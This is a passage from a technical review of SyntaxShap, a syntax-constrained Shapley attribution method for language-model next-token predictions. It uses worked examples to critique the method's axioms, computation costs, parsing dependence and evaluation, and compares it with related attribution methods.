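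The formula also doesn't use the links themselves once the levels are known, so two trees with the same words at each level give the same scores, even if different words depend on each other. The 2024 formula gives each word its own score, although *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes SyntaxShap as evaluating a phrase such as "descending order" as a single unit. "Order" is the head of "descending", so the two words are at different levels, and "order" is added only to coalitions that don't contain "descending".

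The weighted variant, SyntaxShap-W, multiplies each score by 1/*l*. "Dogs" keeps its 0.28, while "loud" drops to 0.11 and "often" to 0.01. Amara and colleagues assume that words near the top of the tree should count for more, because these are usually the verb, the subject and the words that qualify the verb. This may be a reasonable assumption about English, but the weights don't come from measuring the model. Since they favour the main verb by design, a reader can't learn much from the weighted scores about whether a model relies on it.

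### Why the scores don't add up

The three words together raise the probability by 0.60, but the unweighted scores sum to 0.52 and the weighted scores to 0.40. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that SyntaxShap violates the efficiency axiom. They attribute this to *v* being non-monotonic, meaning that adding a word can lower the probability as well as raise it.

This explanation is wrong. In the running example, adding a word never lowers the probability, yet the scores still add up to too little. Ordinary Shapley values satisfy efficiency for any *v*, even if some words lower the probability.

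The actual cause is the way SyntaxShap averages. Writing out the three scores and adding them gives

⅔ *v*(all words) + ⅓ [ *v*(loud) + *v*(dogs) + *v*(often) ] − 5⁄3 *v*(∅)

whereas efficiency requires *v*(all words) − *v*(∅). A theorem by the game theorist Robert Weber, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates, covers the general case. An average of a player's marginal effects satisfies efficiency if and only if it can be written as an average over orders of arrival, where some orders may count more than others. SyntaxShap's average can't be written in this way. "Dogs" only ever joins the empty coalition, so it would have to arrive first in every order. But "loud" and "often" each join the empty coalition a third of the time, so each would also have to arrive first in a third of the orders.

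Restricting the coalitions does not by itself violate efficiency. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) allows any weighting of the orders in which features enter, and gives up only symmetry. It is mainly used for data with known causes and effects, where causes can always enter before their effects. If "dogs" must come first and the other words can follow in either order, "dogs" gets 0.28, "loud" gets the average of 0.30 and 0.28, and "often" gets the average of 0.02 and 0.04.

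| Method | loud | dogs | often | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.187 | 0.397 | 0.017 | 0.60 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetric, "dogs" first | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Asymmetric, "dogs" last | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

But correct sums don't show which scores are best. If "dogs" comes first, the whole benefit of combining "loud" and "dogs" goes to "loud", which then narrowly outranks "dogs". If "dogs" comes last, that benefit goes to "dogs". Causal knowledge can justify choosing one order, but the dependency tree can't, because a grammatical head does not cause its dependents. SyntaxShap avoids the first result because it also measures "loud" without "dogs".

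Of the other three axioms, nullity and additivity still hold. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that every weighted average of marginal effects has both properties, and multiplying the scores by a fixed 1/*l* preserves them. Symmetry holds only within a level, where two words get equal scores if they always have the same effect on *v*. Amara and colleagues write at one point that words at the same level play equal roles and therefore have equal scores, but their own formula gives "loud" and "often", which share a level, scores of 0.22 and 0.02.

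SyntaxShap can give interchangeable words different scores when they are at different levels of the tree. Suppose an input has only two words, a root and its dependent, and *v*(∅) is 0. If either word alone gives 0.1 and both together give 0.5, the Shapley value of each word is 0.25. SyntaxShap gives the root 0.10 and the dependent 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4. If either word alone gives 0.5 and the second adds nothing, the Shapley values are again 0.25 each, but SyntaxShap gives the root 0.50 and the dependent 0.25. These scores sum to 0.75, which is more than the total effect of 0.5. The unweighted method therefore tends to underrate the root when words reinforce each other and overrate it when they are redundant.

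Amara and colleagues argue that losing an axiom does not make the explanations worse, citing research showing that the Shapley axioms can hinder the selection of useful features. This defence is fair if the scores are used only to rank words, but it doesn't cover statements about amounts, such as "this word accounts for half of the rise in probability", which make sense only if the scores add up to the rise. The two-word examples also show that the ranking itself can depend on the tree.

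### The savings in computation

Amara and colleagues measure computation in updates, where one update is one comparison of *v* with and without a word. Exact Shapley values for *n* words take *n* × 2^(*n* − 1) updates, or 24,576 for twelve words. To estimate the number of updates for SyntaxShap, they assume that the words are spread evenly over the levels, so twelve words on four levels means three words per level. Each word then joins 4 coalitions if it is at level 1, 11 at level 2, 18 at level 3 and 25 at level 4. The total is 3 × (4 + 11 + 18 + 25) = 174 updates.

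The approximate formula in the same analysis gives 258, because it counts the empty coalition as if it were a full level. The difference hardly matters next to 24,576. The assumption of equal levels matters more, since a dependency tree has only one word at level 1 and the rest of its shape varies from sentence to sentence:

| Twelve words arranged as | Updates |
|---|---|
| a chain, one word per level | 78 |
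| levels of 1, 3, 4 and 4 words | 204 |
| one root with eleven dependents | 11,276 |

Limiting the word groups therefore reduces computation much more for deep trees than for flat ones. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of words on the widest level. Amara and colleagues excluded inputs of more than 15 tokens from their experiments to limit computation.

Counting updates also overstates how much SyntaxShap reduces computation. With caching, exact Shapley values for twelve words need only 4,096 runs of the model. SyntaxShap on four equal levels needs 155, about 26 times fewer, whereas it needs about 141 times fewer updates. Of those 155 runs, 126 are on sets of words outside the allowed list.

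A version that satisfies efficiency would take even less computation. If words arrived level by level, in every possible order within each level, the same twelve words would need 48 updates and 29 runs, all on allowed coalitions. According to *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022), exact values of this kind can be intractable for a general hierarchy because enumerating the permitted orders is hard. Adding words level by level avoids that problem, since the words on a level can arrive in any order. The drawback, as in the running example, is that the method would never measure a word without all the words above it, and "loud" would rank above "dogs".

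### Split words and parser errors

A language model's tokenizer may split a word that the parser treats as one unit. SyntaxShap then copies the word's node in the tree so that each piece has its own node at the same level. If a tokenizer split "often" into "oft" and "en", level 2 would have three nodes instead of two, and "loud" would join five coalitions instead of three, some of them containing only half of "often". The score of "loud" could therefore change even though the sentence and its dependency parse were unchanged. As with ordinary Shapley values, the scores of the two pieces need not sum to the score of the whole word.

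Amara and colleagues parsed sentences with the spaCy library. Explosion's *en_core_web_sm*, the small English model for the spaCy version they used, finds the right head for 91.75% of words in its standard test. If errors were independent, a ten-word sentence would have a 42% chance of a perfect tree. Errors tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably higher, but imperfect trees must be common.

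Some parsing errors make no difference to SyntaxShap because it uses only the levels of the tree. In "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late", another example from Jurafsky and Martin, the word "late" describes the flight. The simplest left-to-right parsers can't link these two words because the link would cross another one. A parser that wrongly attached "late" to "morning" would still put it at level 3, since both nouns are at level 2. An error that changes a word's level does more damage because it also moves everything below that word and changes the number of coalitions for other words on the affected levels.

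Two correct parses of the same sentence can differ because linguists follow different conventions. Amara and colleagues describe the links in terms of Universal Dependencies, an international standard, but *CAIT* (2026), a parsing toolkit for conversations between children and adults, points out that spaCy's English parser was trained on data from a different annotation scheme. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", Universal Dependencies makes "through" depend on "Denver", which puts "Denver" at level 3 and "through" at level 4. In spaCy's scheme, "Denver" depends on "through", so the levels are swapped. SyntaxShap-W therefore divides the score of "Denver" by three under Universal Dependencies and by four under spaCy's scheme.

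Parsers are also less accurate on text that differs from their training data. On the children's conversations, parsers trained on such speech did much better than spaCy. On parliamentary texts in Katharevousa, a formal, now historical variety of Greek, spaCy's Greek parser found the right head for only 55% of words, according to *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text* (2026). For now, Amara and colleagues recommend SyntaxShap only for English sentences without convoluted grammar.

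### Parsing a sentence before it ends

Explaining a next-word prediction usually means parsing an unfinished sentence, but parsers are trained mostly on finished ones. In *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023) measured how much parsers rely on later words by training parsers for twelve languages to link each word without access to what followed. The best of these found the right head 11.2 percentage points less often, on average, than the best comparable parsers with access to the whole sentence. For English, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 74.7%. Access to one later word raised it to 88.1%.

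The problem is less severe for SyntaxShap, because its parser can use the whole prefix. Only the last word or two lack the words that would normally follow. But the missing words may include the root, and then the parser has to make another word the root. In "Loud dogs often bark", the root is "bark", with "dogs" and "often" as its dependents. Without "bark", the remaining words have no natural root.

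People who annotate trees by hand face the same problem. *The Yahoo Query Treebank, V. 1.0* (Pinter, Reichart and Szpektor, 2016) includes search queries that break off midway, such as "why are russians so". Its rule is to make the remaining word closest to the root of the presumed full tree the new root, and to attach the other dependents to that word. In this query, "so" becomes the root. For "Loud dogs often", the rule produces a tie, because "dogs" and "often" are both one link away from "bark".

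The choice has a large effect on the scores. If "often" is the root, "dogs" is at level 2 and "loud" at level 3:

| Root | loud | dogs | often | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| often | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The ranking stays the same in this case, but the score of "loud" falls by almost a third even though the model, the prefix and the prediction are unchanged. With the weighted variant, the score of "loud" falls from 0.11 to 0.05 and that of "dogs" from 0.28 to 0.15.

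Not every missing word is a root, and spaCy's conventions help keep the root in the prefix. For "A father is not a", spaCy makes "is" the root, which is already present, whereas Universal Dependencies would use the noun that has yet to appear.

### One sentence and one next word

SyntaxShap works on one tree at a time, so it explains predictions from a single sentence. For longer texts, Amara and colleagues suggest parsing each sentence separately and running the method on the trees in parallel, but they acknowledge that this could lose the connections between sentences. If one sentence introduces a dog and the next begins "It often", much of the evidence for "barks" comes from the combination of the two, which a tree for the second sentence doesn't capture. Their experiments also excluded inputs with punctuation and inputs that the parser divided into several parts. These filters and the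 limit of 15 tokens removed around 40% of the sentences in the largest of their three datasets.

SyntaxShap explains only the next token. Because it keeps additivity, it could be extended to longer outputs by summing log-probability scores over the output tokens, as with Shapley values. It would still be unclear how to treat the tokens the model has already generated, which the prompt's dependency tree does not include.

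Amara and colleagues call SyntaxShap model-agnostic, and its formula requires only a probability for each coalition. But their method of removing words requires control over the model's attention, which commercial interfaces generally don't offer. Amara and colleagues provide code for two open-weight models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For a closed model, a user would have to delete or replace words instead, and would still need an interface that returns the probability of the original token.

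## How SyntaxShap was tested

SyntaxShap does not satisfy the efficiency axiom, so the case for using it depends largely on experiments. Amara and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring words are enough to reproduce a prediction, whether explanations change when predictions change, and whether the scores match human expectations.

### Sentences, models and baselines

The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Mistral 7B, which has roughly fifty times as many parameters. The sentences came from three datasets. Generics contains general statements of fact. ROCStories contains five-sentence stories about everyday life, which Amara and colleagues split into single sentences. Negation contains pairs of very short sentences in which one negates the other.

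The SyntaxShap paper removed the last token of every sentence and explained the model's prediction of the next token. For example, GPT-2 continues "Studio executive is an employee of a film" with "studio". Filtering for punctuation and length left about 3,300 Generics sentences and 1,500 ROCStories sentences for Mistral 7B. Most of these sentences have only a few sensible endings, so the results may not carry over to open-ended text.

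They compared SyntaxShap and its weighted variant, SyntaxShap-W, with five baselines:

- Random assigns scores by chance.
- LIME masks random selections of words and fits a linear model to the results, much as KernelSHAP does but with different weights.
- Feature ablation replaces one word at a time and records the change.
- Sampled Shapley uses permutation sampling.
- Partition groups words hierarchically before scoring them.

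### Fidelity, acc@K and div@K

Each test of faithfulness begins by ranking the words of a sentence by score, keeping a fixed share from the top, masking the rest and running the model again. The tests use only this ranking, so they can't show whether the sizes of the scores mean anything.

Fidelity is the sufficiency measure from the first section, averaged over *N* sentences. If ŷ is the model's original prediction and *t* is the percentage of words kept, then

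Fid(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ [ *p*(ŷ | full sentence) − *p*(ŷ | top *t*% of its words) ]

Lower fidelity is better. For "Loud dogs often", SyntaxShap and ordinary Shapley values rank the words in the same order, so they get the same fidelity, 0.32 if we keep one word. The asymmetric version in which "dogs" always comes first would keep "loud" instead of "dogs", and its fidelity would be 0.52.

A model that samples its output may well choose a token other than the most likely one. Amara and colleagues therefore added two measures based on the *K* most likely tokens, and set *K* to 10. The first, acc@K, is the share of the original top *K* tokens that stay in the top *K* after masking, so higher scores are better.

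The second, div@K, takes the *K* tokens that were likeliest after the full sentence and adds up how much probability each one loses:

div@K = (1/*N*) Σ Σₖ [ *p*(ŷₖ | full sentence) − *p*(ŷₖ | top *t*% of its words) ]

Here ŷₖ is the *k*-th likeliest token after the full sentence, and lower is again better. As printed, the formula adds signed differences, so one token's gain can cancel another's loss. Suppose that we keep only "dogs" and that these are the three likeliest continuations in both cases:

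| Next word | After "Loud dogs often" | After "dogs" alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bark | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| howl | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| bite | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The div@3 score is a perfect 0 and acc@3 is a perfect 1, although the most likely word has changed from "bark" to "bite". Fidelity reflects the change, at 0.32. Div@3 would be 0.64 if it were the sum of absolute differences. A div@10 score therefore measures how much probability the original ten tokens lost as a group, and shifts within the group don't affect it. Gains in one sentence can also offset losses in another.

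None of the three measures tests comprehensiveness, and leaving it out can affect which method looks best. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared several attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct. Their gradient-based method did well on a measure related to comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on the one related to sufficiency. They also showed that some existing measures let one method keep more of the input than another. Amara and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the same share of words for every method.

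### Results with half the words kept

The table gives the div@10 scores when the model sees only the top-scoring half of each sentence:

| Method | Mistral 7B: Negation | Mistral 7B: Generics | Mistral 7B: ROCStories | GPT-2: Negation | GPT-2: Generics | GPT-2: ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
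| Feature ablation | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| Partition | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

On Mistral 7B, both versions of SyntaxShap beat every baseline on every dataset. On GPT-2, both lose to feature ablation and sampled Shapley on every dataset, though they beat the other three baselines. Feature ablation performs best on GPT-2, even though it is the simplest method in the comparison and needs only about one run of the model per word.

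For both models, the weighted variant performs better than the unweighted one on Negation and worse on the other two datasets. The weights assume that words near the top of the tree matter more, and these results support that assumption only for very short sentences.

The strangest result in the table is that sampled Shapley does worse than random scores on Mistral 7B, by 0.110, 0.075 and 0.066 on the three datasets. Picking half the words at random would preserve the model's predictions better than picking them with the Shapley estimates. Feature ablation also does worse than random on Mistral 7B, but by smaller margins.

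Noise alone is an unlikely explanation. If the Shapley estimates were pure noise, their score should be close to that of random rankings, not consistently below it. The results also vary little between the four random seeds that Amara and colleagues used. Words with high Shapley values in Mistral 7B may work badly as a set, the method may have removed words differently from the test, or the code may have a bug. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

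An earlier version of the paper makes the result harder to interpret. In that version, Amara and colleagues used exact Shapley values as a baseline, which limited them to short sentences for Mistral 7B (512 from Generics and 608 from ROCStories). On these sentences, exact Shapley values did about as well as SyntaxShap on div@10 and acc@10, and both did better than random scores. The exact values did worse than SyntaxShap only on fidelity, and only for ROCStories. So a poor result on Mistral 7B does not seem to be inherent to Shapley values. However, the two versions used different sentences and different baselines, so the cause of the change can't be determined by comparing them.

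The safest way to judge SyntaxShap on Mistral 7B is to compare it with random scores. SyntaxShap leads sampled Shapley by 0.111 to 0.185, but much of that lead comes from sampled Shapley doing worse than random scores. SyntaxShap leads random scores by 0.075 on Negation, 0.073 on Generics and 0.045 on ROCStories. On GPT-2, where the standard methods work as expected, SyntaxShap leads random scores by about 0.22 on each dataset, and feature ablation leads them by 0.26 to 0.33.

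Even the better scores leave much of the prediction unexplained. On Generics, sampled Shapley's loss of 0.786 means that the ten most likely tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.786 after the full sentence. When the model is given only the half of the words that SyntaxShap selects, the combined probability of those tokens falls by 0.638, to at most 0.362.

### Checks on masking and sentence structure

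Amara and colleagues repeated the faithfulness tests, replacing the low-scoring words with random tokens instead of hiding them from the model's attention. This made little difference for Mistral 7B and gave slightly worse scores for GPT-2, perhaps because random words change the context of the words that remain. The order of the methods stayed the same, so in these tests it did not depend on which of the two forms of masking was used, though both produce unnatural input.

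Another test was whether the scores depend on sentence length or grammatical complexity. Scores were stable for lengths from 5 to 15 tokens. The measure of complexity was the average dependency distance, which is the average number of positions between a word and its head. In "Loud dogs often", with "dogs" as the root, both dependents are next to their head, so the average is 1. In Generics, faithfulness was the same at every distance. In ROCStories, it fell slightly as the distance grew, but only seven sentences had an average above 3 and only three had one of 0.5 or less, so the results at those extremes are weak evidence.

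None of these checks isolates the contribution of grammar. SyntaxShap differs from sampled Shapley in at least two ways. It uses far fewer coalitions, and it chooses them with a dependency tree. Running the method again with the words shuffled among the positions in each tree could separate the two, but none of the five baselines does this. If the shuffled trees gave equally good scores, the benefit would come from the averaging scheme and not from syntax.

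### Coherency

The coherency test checks whether explanations change when the model's prediction changes. Amara and colleagues used sentence pairs from the Negation dataset, such as "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a". They ran the test only on Mistral 7B, whose predictions fit their context better than GPT-2's. The model predicted the same next token for both sentences in 90 of the 267 pairs, including the "mom" pair, where it predicted "super" both times. They expected similar explanations for those 90 pairs and less similar ones for the other 177.

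Amara and colleagues replaced each sentence's scores with ranks and left out the negation word, so that both sentences in a pair had the same number of ranks. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of ranks and compared the average for the 90 pairs with the average for the rest. They counted a larger gap between these averages as better coherency, and concluded that SyntaxShap is more coherent than Shapley-based methods that ignore the links between words.

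The gap can never be very large, because ranks are always positive. If two sentences share four words, ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 in one and 4, 3, 2, 1 in the other, the cosine similarity of the ranks is still 0.67. This is the lowest possible value for four words, so a gap that looks small on the usual scale from 0 to 1 may be substantial.

A more serious problem is that a model can predict the same word for different reasons. It might predict "super" after "A mom is a" mainly because of "mom", and after "A mom is not a" mainly because of "not a". Faithful explanations of the two predictions would then differ, and the test would penalize that difference. The test also leaves out the rank of the negation, although the negation is what distinguishes the sentences. And a method could consistently pick the wrong words in both sentences of a pair and still be coherent. Coherency is therefore better understood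 as a test of whether an explainer responds to changes in the model's output than of whether its explanations are right.

### Negations that the prediction seems to ignore

The last test uses sentences in which the model seems to have missed a negation. Given "A father is not a", for example, the model may predict "father". Most people would guess that "not" had no effect on the prediction, and would expect a good explanation to give "not" a low score. Amara and colleagues call an explanation semantically aligned if it meets this expectation.

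Amara and colleagues found 22 such cases. The negation ranked first in more than 80% of them. Since the sentences have around five words, a random ranking would put the negation first only about 20% of the time, so this result is unlikely to be chance. They infer that faithful explanations need not match human expectations, and that models reason differently from people.

This inference assumes the ranking is faithful for these sentences. Nobody knows how much "not" contributed to each prediction, so a surprising rank could come from the model or the explainer.

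The way SyntaxShap computes a score shows how the explainer could be responsible. In "A father is not a", spaCy makes "is" the root, with "father" and "not" at level 2 and the first "A" at level 3. If the last "a" is also at level 2, SyntaxShap scores "not" by adding it to five coalitions, which produces these inputs:

- "not"
- "is not"
- "father is not"
- "is not a"
- "father is not a"

Only the last is close to the real sentence, and it determines just a fifth of the score. The method never compares the complete sentence with and without "not". A high score for "not" could therefore reflect how Mistral 7B handles fragments such as "is not" and reveal little about how it handled the complete sentence.

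The ranking could also be right and the human guess about the model wrong. Suppose "father" has a probability of 0.20 after "A father is not a" but only 0.05 after "A father is a". Then "not" raises the probability of "father", even though the resulting sentence is a contradiction. The model would have used the negation, but not as a person would. Running the model on both sentences would be a simple check, and the Negation dataset already pairs them.

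In the earlier version of the paper, Amara and colleagues ran the same test on 15 cases and got nearly the opposite result. SyntaxShap and SyntaxShap-W ranked the negation third or lower in 80% of the cases. LIME and exact Shapley values did so in 60%, while Partition ranked it first or second in 60%. All these methods were explaining the same model on the same sentences, so at least some of the differences in rank must have come from the methods rather than the model.

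Those percentages are also less impressive than they look. A random ranking of a five-word sentence puts any given word third or lower 60% of the time, the same rate as LIME and exact Shapley values. With 15 cases, the difference between 60% and 80% is three sentences.

Amara and colleagues took the earlier result as a success for SyntaxShap because the method gave a low rank to words that the model had apparently ignored. They took the later result, a high rank, as evidence that models differ from people. If both interpretations are allowed, no rank counts against the explainer. A more informative test would use a model whose handling of negation researchers already know, for instance because they trained it to disregard the word "not".

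### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or a test of SyntaxShap on a model newer than Mistral 7B.

SyntaxShap's inventors left it out of their next comparison because it explains the probability of particular tokens, which makes it unsuitable for full responses. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduced ConceptX, which scores only the content words of a prompt and measures how the meaning of the whole response changes. In that comparison, they tested ConceptX against TokenSHAP and random scores on Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4o mini. ConceptX still uses spaCy, but to find nouns, verbs and other content words rather than to build coalitions from a tree.

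The ConceptX paper replaces removed words with ellipses and cites the SyntaxShap masking comparison as evidence that the form of masking makes no significant difference. But that comparison covered only next-token predictions, and it found a small difference on GPT-2.

Other researchers have mostly described SyntaxShap without testing it. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) repeats the favourable findings on faithfulness and coherency. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* argues that a method based on surface syntax can overlook the concepts that matter to a reader, but it compares its own method only with random scores and scores from a language model. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that lets users choose which words to group together, cites SyntaxShap only as a precedent for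 using Partition as a baseline. In the CafGa study, four experts preferred Partition's explanations in 8% of comparisons, so beating Partition may not be a demanding test.

The datasets and code for the experiments are publicly available. The instructions from Amara and colleagues list options for LIME, Shapley values, Partition and both versions of SyntaxShap, but no option for feature ablation, the method that did best on GPT-2.

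## Other uses of sentence structure, and whether models follow it

SyntaxShap limits coalitions by tree level, but other Shapley-style methods use language structure differently. Some use only a word's neighbours. Others treat phrases as units or split a text into smaller and smaller pieces. All of them assume that some groups of words interact much more than others, so that they can skip most coalitions and lose little accuracy.

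### Neighbouring words

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) starts from a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" carries little sentiment by itself. Its effect comes from the nearby words "heartwarming" and "entertaining", so a method might estimate that effect well without using the rest of the review.

L-Shapley (for "local") computes each word's ordinary Shapley value using only that word and its *k* nearest words on each side, with all other words removed. In "Loud dogs often" with *k* = 1, "loud" has only "dogs" as a neighbour, so its score is the average of 0.08 and 0.30, or 0.19. "Dogs" has both other words as neighbours and keeps its Shapley value of 0.397, while "often" gets 0.02. The scores sum to 0.607 instead of 0.60 because each is computed from a different set of words. For a twenty-word sentence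 with *k* = 2, L-Shapley needs about 320 runs of the model instead of over a million.

C-Shapley (for "connected") also requires the words in a coalition to form an unbroken run. It skips fragments such as "It not heartwarming" because they rarely occur in real text. A run of *u* words has a weight of 2 / [*u*(*u* + 1)(*u* + 2)], which is 1/3 for one word, 1/12 for two and 1/30 for three. This is the chance that, in a random order, the rest of the run comes before the word being scored and the words on either side of the run come after it. The formula assumes a word on either side, so the weights need adjusting at the ends of a sentence. With that adjustment, the scores are 0.183 for "loud", 0.397 for "dogs" and 0.013 for "often". C-Shapley still produces some broken fragments, since taking "dogs" out of the middle of the prefix leaves "loud often".

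Chen, Song and colleagues prove that both methods stay close to the Shapley value if a word is nearly independent of distant words, given the nearby words and the output. Ordinary sentences can break this condition. In "Loud, badly trained dogs", "loud" is three places away from the noun it describes, so L-Shapley with *k* = 2 leaves out "dogs" when it scores "loud", and vice versa.

However, the definition works with any network of links between words, including a dependency tree. In "Loud dogs often", the tree links the same pairs as the word order does, so the scores would be the same. L-Shapley ignores the direction of the links, so its scores, unlike SyntaxShap's, wouldn't depend on which word the parser makes the root. Chen, Song and colleagues tested only word order for text, so it is an open question whether a tree would improve the scores.

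Chen, Song and colleagues compared the methods on three text classifiers by masking the top-scoring words and measuring how much the predicted class's score fell. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat the alternatives on news articles. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and L-Shapley did poorly. They suggest that the Yahoo! classifier relied on longer runs of words than L-Shapley could cover with *k* = 1.

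Later results were less favourable. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, ran a similar test on three other classifiers. On single sentences from film reviews, L-Shapley and C-Shapley did worse on all three than leave-one-out, which scores each word by removing it alone. With BERT, the most accurate classifier, deleting the top-scoring words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.464 for leave-one-out, 0.435 for L-Shapley and 0.410 for C-Shapley. On full-length reviews, L-Shapley did slightly better than leave-one-out.

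### Phrases as single units

A constituency parse divides a sentence into nested phrases instead of linking pairs of words. In "Loud dogs often", "loud dogs" is a noun phrase and "often" is outside it.

GrammarSHAP, by Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022), runs KernelSHAP at each level of the parse, from single words up to whole sentences, and treats every phrase at that level as one feature. With "loud dogs" as a unit, our example has only two features. The phrase adds 0.58 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after "often", so it scores 0.59, and "often" scores 0.01. These sum to 0.60, as efficiency requires. But scores from different levels are inconsistent: the Shapley values of "loud" and "dogs" as separate words sum to 0.583, not 0.59.

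The evidence for GrammarSHAP is thin. Mosca and colleagues timed it on 20 texts and compared a few explanations by eye. GrammarSHAP took 183 seconds on average on a laptop, against 3,554 seconds for a version that adds up KernelSHAP's word scores and 2 seconds for SHAP's Partition explainer. In the comparison by eye, they found that it picked out both positive and negative phrases in mixed reviews, which the alternatives tended to miss. Mosca and colleagues name quantitative evaluation as their first priority for future work.

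The LS-Tree method of Chen and Jordan (2019) also uses a constituency parse, but fits one set of word scores to all the phrases at once. It uses least squares to make the scores in each phrase sum as closely as possible to that phrase's value. If we measure value as the rise over the empty prefix, the targets are 0.08 for "loud", 0.28 for "dogs", 0 for "often", 0.58 for "loud dogs" and 0.60 for the full prefix. The best-fitting scores are 0.165 for "loud", 0.365 for "dogs" and 0.035 for "often". The method takes little compute, since a tree that always splits in two has only 2*n* − 1 phrases for *n* words. However, the scores sum to 0.565 rather than 0.60, and "often" gets more than twice its Shapley value because the fit spreads the effect of combining "loud" and "dogs" over all three words.

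### The Owen value

The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such formulas, describes it as the Shapley value applied in two stages, first between the groups and then within them. Equivalently, it averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another.

If "loud dogs" is a group, "often" can't arrive between the two words. This rules out two of the six orders and leaves four:

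| Order of arrival | loud | dogs | often |
|---|---|---|---|
| loud, dogs, often | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| dogs, loud, often | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| often, loud, dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| often, dogs, loud | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Average (Owen value) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Every row sums to 0.60, so the averages do too, whereas SyntaxShap's scores sum to less. The Owen value also removes the inconsistency between levels in GrammarSHAP, because the scores for "loud" and "dogs" now sum to 0.59, the score for the phrase as a unit.

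The general formula, as given in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025), is

φ(*i*) = Σ Σ [ *v*(*Q* ∪ *T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*Q* ∪ *T*) ] / [ *m* × *b* × C(*m* − 1, *r*) × C(*b* − 1, *t*) ]

Here *m* is the number of groups and *b* is the number of words in *i*'s group. *Q* contains all the words from *r* of the other groups, and *T* contains *t* other words from *i*'s own group. C(*a*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *a*. The sums run over every possible *Q* and *T*.

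For twelve words grouped into four phrases of three, computing Owen values takes 208 runs of the model, compared with 4,096 for exact Shapley values. But the Owen value gives up full symmetry, so words that contribute equally can receive different values. Suppose a prediction requires all three words of an input, so that *v* is 1 when they are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two words form a group, their Owen values are 1/4 each and the third word's is 1/2. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), who apply the Owen value to images in their O-Shap method, therefore require symmetry only within a group.

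The scores therefore depend on the grouping. The effect is small in the running example, where grouping "dogs often" instead would give 0.18, 0.40 and 0.02. In the three-word example, grouping any two words doubles the third word's score relative to the other two.

### Splitting a text from the top down

A text can have groups within groups, such as words within phrases within sentences. The Partition explainer in SHAP, a widely used software library, computes Owen values through every level of such a hierarchy. If every split divides a group roughly in half, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of words instead of exponentially.

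Another advantage, according to SHAP's documentation, is that a group's total credit doesn't depend on what happens when its members are separated. The 0.59 for "loud dogs" comes from four measurements (the empty prefix, "loud dogs", "often" and the full prefix), so an odd model output for a fragment like "loud often" can't affect it. That output can still change how the 0.59 is split between the two words.

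When the number of model runs is limited, the explainer stops early and assigns credit to whole chunks of text, as the page on SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes. If it stopped after separating "loud dogs" from "often", it would give "loud" and "dogs" 0.295 each, and a reader might conclude that the two words matter equally.

The Partition explainer needs a hierarchy before it starts. HEDGE, the method that Chen, Zheng and Ji introduced, finds one by measuring interactions in the model. The interaction of two pieces of text is

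*v*(both) − *v*(first) − *v*(second) + *v*(neither)

A positive result means the pieces have more effect together than separately, and a negative one means their effects overlap. HEDGE starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. When other pieces are nearby, it averages the interaction over coalitions of those pieces.

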